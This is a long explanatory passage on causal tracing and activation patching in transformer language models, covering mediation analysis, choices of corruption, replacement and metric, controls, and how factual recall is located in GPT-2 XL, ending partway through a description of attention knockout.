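# Causal tracing of information flow across layers in transformer language models

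## What causal tracing measures in a transformer

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model carry the information behind a prediction. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one of these states, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for many states maps where in the network, and at which word of the prompt, that information lies. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Much of the work using it concerns decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, which predict text one token at a time.

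Causal tracing can identify which states are important, but determining how information travelled between them takes further experiments. The design of those experiments depends on what the transformer architecture permits.

### One prompt through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Their main model was GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the prompt has six positions. For each position i the model takes a stored vector for the token, adds a vector that encodes the position, and so obtains the embedding, h(i, 0). Every layer l then updates the vector at every position by addition:

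h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term h(i, l−1) is the previous layer's output vector. The attention sublayer adds a(i, l), and the feed-forward sublayer (MLP) adds m(i, l).

An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL. To update the position of "downtown", a head compares a query vector computed there with a key vector at each position from "The" up to "downtown" itself. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The heads' outputs add up to a(i, l). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe moving information between tokens as a head's fundamental action. They also point out that which positions a head copies from is separable from what it copies.

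The MLP works on one position at a time. It takes the sum h(i, l−1) + a(i, l), normalises it, expands it with one matrix (typically to four times the width), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and returns the result to the original width with a second matrix. The tracing method also applies to models that run attention and the MLP in parallel, where the MLP does not receive a(i, l) from its own layer.

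After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from only the vector at the final position, "downtown". It multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

For the running prompt, GPT-2 XL computes 288 vectors, one for each of the six positions at each of the 48 layers, in addition to the six embeddings. Its 1,200 attention heads add their outputs to this grid. Causal tracing can replace any of these vectors or outputs.

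### What the architecture allows

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Because every update is an addition, the final vector at the last position T is a plain sum over all L layers:

h(T, L) = h(T, 0) + a(T, 1) + m(T, 1) + … + a(T, L) + m(T, L)

The stream does no processing of its own. It is a channel that every layer reads from and writes to.

The additions and the MLPs act within a single position, so "Space Needle" can influence the vector at "downtown" only through attention. Information about the landmark must therefore pass through at least one attention head before the output, perhaps in several steps through "is" or "in". It can only move forward, because a head at "Needle" cannot use information from later words. No attention follows the last layer, so replacing the state at "Needle" after that layer has zero effect on the next token by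 construction.

The distance between two layers does very little to limit whether the later one can use the earlier one's output. Layer 5's output stays in the residual stream, where layer 6, layer 30 and the unembedding can all read it equally directly. Elhage and colleagues describe this with "virtual weights", the product of an earlier component's output matrix and a later component's input matrix. This product gives the extent to which the later component reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads in neighbouring layers can write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. The fact that two layers are adjacent is therefore not evidence that one depends on the other. If layers 20 and 21 both matter for "Seattle", layer 21 may be using layer 20's output, or the two may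 be adding separate contributions that combine only at the end.

The same persistence makes it hard to tell which layer added a piece of information. A vector at layer 30 may contain the city because layer 29 put it there, or because layer 12 did and no later layer has removed it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some MLP neurons and heads do remove information from the stream, by writing the negative of what they read.

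### Reading a state versus changing it

Another way to look for information, which takes less computation, is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal vectors. If a probe predicts the right city from the vector at "downtown" after layer 20, the city is recoverable from that vector, but later layers may not use it. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and its accuracy has no connection to the model's own predictions.

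*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer computes three values, i + j, i + j + k and k, which have output weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first hidden value recovers i + j perfectly, and i + j looks like the intermediate step a person would take. But because its output weight is zero, overwriting that value never changes the network's answer, which always equals the second hidden value, even when that value is overwritten.

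Similarly, Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained models' internal vectors. Attention weights are a poor substitute for a probe, too. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) judge them quite insufficient for strong conclusions about the flow of information. This is consistent with the distinction Elhage and colleagues describe, since a large attention weight on "Needle" shows where a head copies from but not what it copies.

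Millière and Buckner take their notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Scientists can rarely meet that standard in a brain or an economy, but they can meet it almost exactly in a neural network because they can set any internal value and hold the others fixed.

### Total and indirect effects

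The quantities that causal tracing reports come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect according to the route it takes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own influence on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator. Write x* for the reference condition (no drug), x for the changed one (drug), Y for the outcome, and Z(x) for the amount of aspirin a patient takes under x. Then

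total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

The indirect effect is what happens if doctors withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The direct effect is what happens if doctors give the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without it. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but generally not in nonlinear ones.

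The definition is hard to apply to patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) noted that language models don't have this problem, because a researcher can run a model on the same sentence repeatedly, under any intervention.

In their worked example, Vig and colleagues measure gender bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", the model assigned about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", it assigned 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They express the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", and compute the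 ratio again.

Meng and colleagues apply the same definitions to facts, with three runs. The clean run processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves all its states. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" damages the prediction. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single state h(i, l) receives its saved clean value. The corrupted prompt plays the part of x*, the clean prompt that of x:

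total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect of h(i, l) = P(Seattle, corrupted with h(i, l) clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Suppose the probabilities were 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, and 0.25 in the corrupted run with the state restored. The total effect would be 0.55, and the indirect effect of that state would be 0.20. Meng and colleagues found the direct effect noisy and uninformative, so they did not build on it.

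An indirect effect includes everything that follows from replacing a state, by every route from that state to the output. It also reflects the earlier computation that produced the state. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that a component in layer N, saved from the clean run, has already received clean inputs from every layer below. A large effect at layer 20 therefore means that the state there holds enough information to shift the answer, though earlier layers may have computed that information.

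### What a causal chain requires

Suppose that replacing state A, at "Needle" in layer 10, changes the score for "Seattle", and that replacing state B, at "downtown" in layer 30, does too. These two results do not support the path A → B → output, because neither experiment measured A's effect on B.

A causal chain is a sequence of internal states in which interventions have shown that each state depends on the one before it and affects the output. To test whether one state depends on another, the researcher changes the earlier state and measures the later one instead of the final score. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows that measuring only the final score can miss these dependencies. Earlier work had looked for features (interpretable patterns of activity) that affect the next-token score when the small model Pythia 70M continues a numbered list. In the resulting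 graph, a feature for "next item in a sequence" appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran the same procedure with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from detectors of single numbers in layer 0, through detectors of number sequences in layer 1, to detectors of increasing sequences in layer 2.

Counterfactual dependence is not transitive. B can depend on A, and an outcome on B, without the outcome depending on A. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. Each possible value of B must result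 from some value of A, and B must lie on every causal path from A to the outcome. The hiker example violates the second condition because the boulder threatens the hiker directly as well as causing the hiker to duck.

Transformers routinely violate this condition because the residual stream offers a way around almost any head or neuron. Mueller suggests that the entire residual vector could count as a bottleneck, though it is hard to interpret. The residual vectors at all six positions after layer 30 together form a bottleneck for information about the landmark, but the vector at "downtown" alone does not, as long as heads in layer 31 and above can still attend to "Needle".

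If B is not a bottleneck, a further experiment can show how much of A's effect passes through it. The researcher changes A, holds B at its original value, and measures the remaining effect. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast the case where A acts only through B with one where A acts on the output directly while B reads from A and merely boosts or dampens the signal. Replacing one component at a time gives the same results in both cases. With B held fixed, none of the effect remains in the first case, but part of it remains in the second.

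### Origins and names

The method has two origins, one of which is Pearl's definitions. Vig and colleagues first applied these to deep language models, with neurons and attention heads as mediators. They found that the effect of gender was concentrated in a few places. In GPT-2 small, switching 10 attention heads matched the effect of switching all 144. Meng and colleagues cite both works, and coined the term "causal tracing" for their own version when they used it to locate factual recall.

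The other line of work tests whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions alongside probes for this purpose in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, and the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues developed the technique under the name interchange intervention. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two at a certain location. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state at that location with its state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This test is harder to pass by accident because it requires an exact answer, whereas mediation analysis measures the size of an effect.

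Causal tracing and related methods all save a state from one run, insert it into another, and continue that run. This operation is now commonly called "activation patching". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising as other names for it, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. In November 2026, *PatchLens*, which adapts such tools for non-experts, still presented activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

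Researchers use the terms "patching", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" inconsistently. Some also count setting a state to zero or to its average as patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reserves "causal tracing" for inserting clean states into a corrupted run, and "resample ablation" for inserting corrupted states into a clean run. "Causal tracing" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it can mean either the noise-based procedure of Meng and colleagues or any insertion of clean states into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it for either.

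## Choosing the prompts, the replacement and the measure

The result of a trace depends on how the two prompts differ, which run receives the replacement, what the replacement is, and which number is used to measure the model's answer. Researchers have made each of these choices differently, and some of the differences change which layers and heads appear to matter.

### What the two prompts differ in

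Patching can detect a state only if it differs between the two runs. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the corrupted one is "The Eiffel Tower is in downtown". A head that carries the identity of the landmark has different outputs in the two runs, so swapping them can change the answer. A head that detects English text has roughly the same output in both, so swapping it has little effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of contrast determines what is traced. For a prompt about the Colosseum, replacing the landmark with the Louvre traces the landmark, translating the sentence into Italian traces the language, and changing "city of" to "country of" traces which attribute the model retrieves.

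Two contrasts can trace different information even when they change the answer in the same way. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), the clean prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple". One corruption replaces "apple" with "ada", and the other asks for p's instead of a's. Both change the correct answer from one to two, but the first contrast traces the word and the second traces the letter being counted. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly uses two corruptions for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content.

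Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploration, because they narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit handles.

The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, or position 3 in one run will not correspond to position 3 in the other. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how models recover from damaged inputs, limits its patching to replaced and misspelled words and leaves out corruptions that delete words or add distractors. Li and Janson (2024) write in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a well-matched prompt may be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially more general behaviours.

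### Noise or a matched prompt

Adding noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids the matching problem because it needs no second prompt. But a noised prompt has no definite wrong answer, and the result is sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than they used, the model can still produce the right completion.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement by a similar token in several settings. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and used GPT-2 XL, as Meng and colleagues had. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at the last token of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, a result that had supported the view that early-middle MLPs recall facts. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with token replacement.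 This doesn't establish that the peak is an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is. On some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the effects were more sharply concentrated with token replacement than with noise.

The five-layer window also raises the peak. In the original setting, which uses noise as the replacement and probability as the measure, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same MLPs one at a time. A window result therefore describes the joint effect of several layers and does not show that the fact is stored in the middle one.

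Zhang and Nanda's second test used indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, which gave them a basis for comparison. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and restored one head at a time on 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The circuit includes three name movers, which copy the answer to the output, and four S-inhibition heads, which control where the name movers attend. With probability as the measure, token replacement detected one name mover and three S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads.

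A possible reason is that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged, but noise splits the weight, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference (the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one) under token replacement, but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend matched prompts wherever the tokens can be aligned.

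Researchers using a matched prompt must still choose which word to change. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they detected all three with almost every combination of corruption method and measure.

A matched prompt also doesn't guarantee natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius r, copying the first coordinate of the natural state (r, 0) into another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Both values come from real runs, but no real run combines them. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts in three common techniques that alter part of a state. The shift is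 harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is worrying if the unnatural state activates a normally inactive pathway and still produces the expected answer, because the output then appears to confirm the hypothesis.

### Restoring an answer or breaking it

A patch can go in either direction. Denoising puts a clean state into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, that state was enough to restore it, given everything the two prompts share. Noising puts a corrupted state into the clean run. If the answer breaks, the clean version of that state was necessary for it. To show why the two methods can give different results, Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C affects the output.

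Suppose C is active only if A and B both carry the right signal. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds A, B and C. Denoising just A or just B does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C.

Now suppose that either signal is enough. Denoising A, B or C restores the answer, so denoising finds all three. Noising A alone doesn't change the answer because B still supplies the signal, and the same is true of noising B with A intact. Noising therefore finds only C, and a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

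Their example of the first kind is an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean output already reflects both words. If the prompts instead differ only in the word "Nobel", the embedding of "Peace" is the same in both runs, so restoring the head alone brings back "Prize".

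Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. In the AND group, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In the OR group, removing one had little effect, and in the additive group, removing a second clearly added to the damage. These results fit the labels, but the check is not fully independent, because removing a connection closely resembles the noising used to sort them. The sorting also requires both searches to return about the same number of connections, or additive ones are mislabelled. The OR connections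 almost always came from components with the same function, which fits the idea that they are backups.

The set of components a prediction needs can also differ in size from a set that is enough to produce it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing 13 of these changed a typical prediction, but 8 were enough to produce the original token when all the others at that position were set to zero.

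### What to put in a state's place

Noising takes its replacement from a matched prompt. Ablation aims to remove a state's information altogether, and for this a researcher can use zeros, an average or the state from an unrelated prompt. The difference is easiest to see by writing a head's output on prompt x as

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is its average over many prompts and δ(x) is what varies from prompt to prompt. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x). Resample ablation also keeps μ, but it replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), the variation belonging to some other prompt x′.

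Each of these can create a state that never occurred in training. Later layers have always received μ, so removing it by zero ablation can cause damage unrelated to the current prompt. Using an average avoids this, but the average of "Seattle" states and "Paris" states need not resemble any state the model produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to use values from another input. A resampled vector is one the model does produce, but it may conflict with the rest of the run, for example if one head's output encodes Paris while every other head's encodes Seattle.

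Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation does harm. Deletion is the loss of what the state said about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of something false or inconsistent that misleads later layers. Only deletion measures how much the model relied on the state. To reduce spoofing, they replace the state with a constant a*, chosen by gradient descent so that the ablated model stays as close as possible to the original:

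a* = the value a that minimises the average loss between the model with the state set to a and the intact model

Because a* is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about the current one. Zeros, the mean and resampled states contain none either, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So for the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was not due to lost information. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to that from matched-prompt replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

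Other experiments found closer agreement between replacement methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the same part of GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall whether the replacement was zeros, means or states from another prompt. That part was the first layer's MLP, which has a large effect on GPT-2 whatever the task, so the agreement is weak evidence about components specific to factual recall.

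Much of the disagreement may come from differences between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation in seven models. The two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, at 0.77 in Gemma and at only 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in the five models with high correlations, so the two replacements were nearly the same, but in GPT-2 the averages were often not close to zero. Zero ablation is therefore least trustworthy in the GPT-2 family, which researchers used for much of the early work.

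### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the probability of the right answer, which Meng and colleagues used. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Zhang and Nanda. Each component's addition to the residual stream changes the logit difference by an amount that would be independent of the other additions if not for the final normalisation, and is still approximately so. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so the same addition can change it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

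To compare prompts, researchers usually put the result on a scale where the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run, and 1 after restoring one state. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50%. The probability of "Seattle" also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. The table below shows two cases with these same logit differences. In the first, only the two cities have non-negligible probability. In the second, the logit of "Paris" stays at 12, and the rest of the vocabulary together adds as much to the softmax denominator as one token with a logit of 18.

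| Run | Logit difference | Probability, two cities only | Probability, many competing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| Corrupted | −2 | 11.9% | 0.03% |
| Patched | 1 | 73.1% | 0.67% |
| Recovery | 50% | 71% | 5% |

In the last column, the probability changes by about 0.6 percentage points, so a researcher who plots probabilities could easily dismiss a state that closes half the gap between the two cities.

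The same thing happens in real traces. In their factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with that at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the measure reversed which tokens mattered more. The special role of the last subject token therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

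Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. The IOI circuit has two such heads, the negative name movers. With token replacement, the right name has an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Restoring a negative name mover can lower this by at most 0.03, because a probability cannot go below zero. Restoring one of them lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass the detection threshold, but both heads were detectable when the measure was logit difference.

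The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises if the right answer's logit increases or the wrong answer's decreases. In a corrupted run the wrong answer usually has a much higher logit, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its predictions will look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. The log probability of the right answer doesn't depend on the choice of one wrong answer, but it stops rising once the right answer is clearly the most likely. Accuracy changes only if patching a component pushes the answer over a threshold, so it is poorly suited to exploration but is a reasonable final test of a whole circuit.

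KL divergence compares the full distributions over the vocabulary. For clean probabilities P and patched probabilities Q, it is the sum, over all tokens t, of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so any deviation from the clean run, in either direction, makes it positive. The drawback is that it also includes changes unrelated to the choice between Seattle and Paris.

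For noising, the effect is measured from the clean run, as (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). If putting the corrupted version of the same state into the clean run lowered the logit difference from 4 to 3, the loss would be 1/6, or 17%. The restored and lost fractions would match if the effects of different states added up. If restoring a state recovers 50% but corrupting it loses only 17%, other states can probably compensate for it.

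### Controls

Even a large recovery should be compared with controls. The simplest is to copy a state from the clean run back into the clean run, which must reproduce the original logits apart from rounding error. If it does not, the code is probably reading from one place and writing to another. The architecture provides two further checks. The state at "The" comes before the words that differ, so it is identical in both runs and patching it must have no effect. Replacing the residual vectors at all positions after any one layer with their clean-run values must restore the clean answer completely.

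Researchers can test what a patch carries by changing the donor, the prompt that supplies the state. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models patterns of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeats the first, and asked them to complete a new one. Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. Inserting the outputs of a set of heads from a ten-example run into the one-example run raised accuracy to 88%. These outputs might have carried the rule or just the answer, so Wessel also used donors that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens, and patched only the heads thought to apply the rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy reached 83% with both these donors and the matched ones. The different-token donors had 69% of the matched donors' effect in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B, which suggests that the heads in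 those two models also carry something tied to particular tokens.

A third control replaces random components of the same kind in the same layers. Matching the layers matters because some, such as the first MLP in GPT-2, have large effects on every task. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) fixed 30 heads of GPT-2 small at their average outputs, which removed 94.7% of the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence. Fixing five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The gap was much smaller in the work on syntactic agreement, where mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average and ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the drop was therefore not specific to the selected units.

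Ablating a set of components can do more harm than ablating a random set even if the components aren't specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. The circuits shared most of their components, largely MLPs. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, but their conclusions also held with mean ablation. To test whether some heads handle landmarks in particular, comparing them with heads that matter for another task is more demanding than comparing them with random heads.

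Finally, researchers often keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. If GPT-2 XL does not complete the clean prompt with "Seattle", there is no correct answer for a patch to restore. Ideally the model also gives the expected answer to the corrupted prompt, since a small gap between the runs makes the recovery score unstable. If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run and 3.5 in the corrupted run, a shift of only 0.5 counts as full recovery. Filtering prompts this way can remove much of the data. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts correctly. A trace restricted to those prompts describes how the model recalls facts it knows, but not what goes wrong when it fails.

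## Locating a fact and the layers where it moves

Researchers developed two basic sweeps while studying factual recall. One restores a single state at a time in a corrupted run to find where information about the subject lies. The other stops the final position from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time, to find the layers where that information moves.

### Restoring one state at a time

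Meng and colleagues ran the first sweep on 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They added Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, and drew ten noise samples for each prompt. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Because prompts differ in length, they averaged the indirect effects at each layer by the role of the token, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt.

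Restoring a single vector had large effects in two regions. The late site is in the last layers at the last position, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the running example). Its average effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half of the total effect.

Later words cannot influence the vector at "Needle", so it would be the same if the sentence continued with "was built in" instead of "is in downtown". The vector can therefore hold only information about the subject that is not specific to either continuation, and later positions must select the answer from it.

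Meng and colleagues also tested whether attention or the MLPs put this information there. Restoring the output of a single attention sublayer or MLP generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window of attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8.7 points for a single residual vector, because that vector includes the additions of all earlier layers.

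Results for individual facts varied a lot around these averages. For a typical prompt, restoring some window of MLPs recovered the answer almost completely. The best window for each prompt raised the probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because the highest of many noisy scores will exceed their average. But some prompts clearly departed from the usual pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". When the model guessed with low confidence that a musician played the piano, no window of MLPs within the name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt.

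Meng and colleagues still found the early site when they also corrupted the token after the subject, and when they drew the noise to match the mean and covariance of real embeddings. Noise at one standard deviation instead of three was too weak for tracing. All of these checks used noise, however, and Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker MLP peak when they replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise.

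### Freezing the MLPs

The sweep finds important MLP outputs and important residual vectors, but it does not establish that the vectors have their effect through the MLPs. Meng and colleagues tested this by severing the MLPs from the rest of the computation. They saved the output of every MLP at the subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean vector at that token, as before, but forced the MLPs there to keep their saved outputs:

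severed effect of h(i, l) = P(Seattle, corrupted with h(i, l) clean and every m(i, ·) held at its corrupted value) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Only the MLPs above layer l matter here, because restoring h(i, l) already overwrites the sum of everything below it at that position. If a restored vector still has its full effect, its effect does not depend on the later MLPs. If the effect disappears, the vector worked by giving them a clean input.

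Freezing the MLPs removed the effect of vectors in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect of vectors in higher layers. This fits an account in which an early vector identifies the Space Needle, the middle MLPs add the model's stored information about it, and a later vector already contains that information. Freezing the attention sublayers at the same token produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the experiment on the newer model Gemma-2-2B and found the largest gap between severing MLPs and severing attention in layers 3 to 10.

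The test changes one state while holding another fixed, so it gives evidence of dependence that the first sweep cannot. Restoring a vector in layer 5 leaves more frozen MLPs above it than restoring one in layer 25, so early vectors would lose more of their effect even if every MLP contributed equally. The attention control helps rule out this explanation because it freezes just as many sublayers. But the severed run still combines a clean vector with MLP outputs computed from a noised subject, and some of the loss may come from that mismatch. The test also cannot identify which MLPs the early vectors' effect depends on, because it freezes all the MLPs at the token together.

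Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Blocking attention

The last step of this proposal is about movement between positions, which only attention can carry out. To test it, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout. It uses a part of the transformer that already exists, the mask that prevents a position from attending to later words. Before a head turns its match scores into weights, it adds a mask value M(r, c) to the score between the reading position r and the source position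 c:

weight(r, c) = exp(score(r, c) + M(r, c)) / Σ over c′ of exp(score(r, c′) + M(r, c′))

M is normally 0 for the current and earlier positions and −∞ for later ones. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so later positions get no weight. To block attention from "downtown" to "Needle", the researcher also sets M to −∞ for that pair in every head of the chosen layers.

When attention to a token is blocked, the remaining weights still sum to one. Suppose a head at "downtown" gives weights of 0.6 to "Needle", 0.3 to "in" and 0.1 to "downtown" itself. Blocking "Needle" changes these to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This removes the head's input from "Needle" and amplifies its input from the other two tokens, and either change can affect the prediction.

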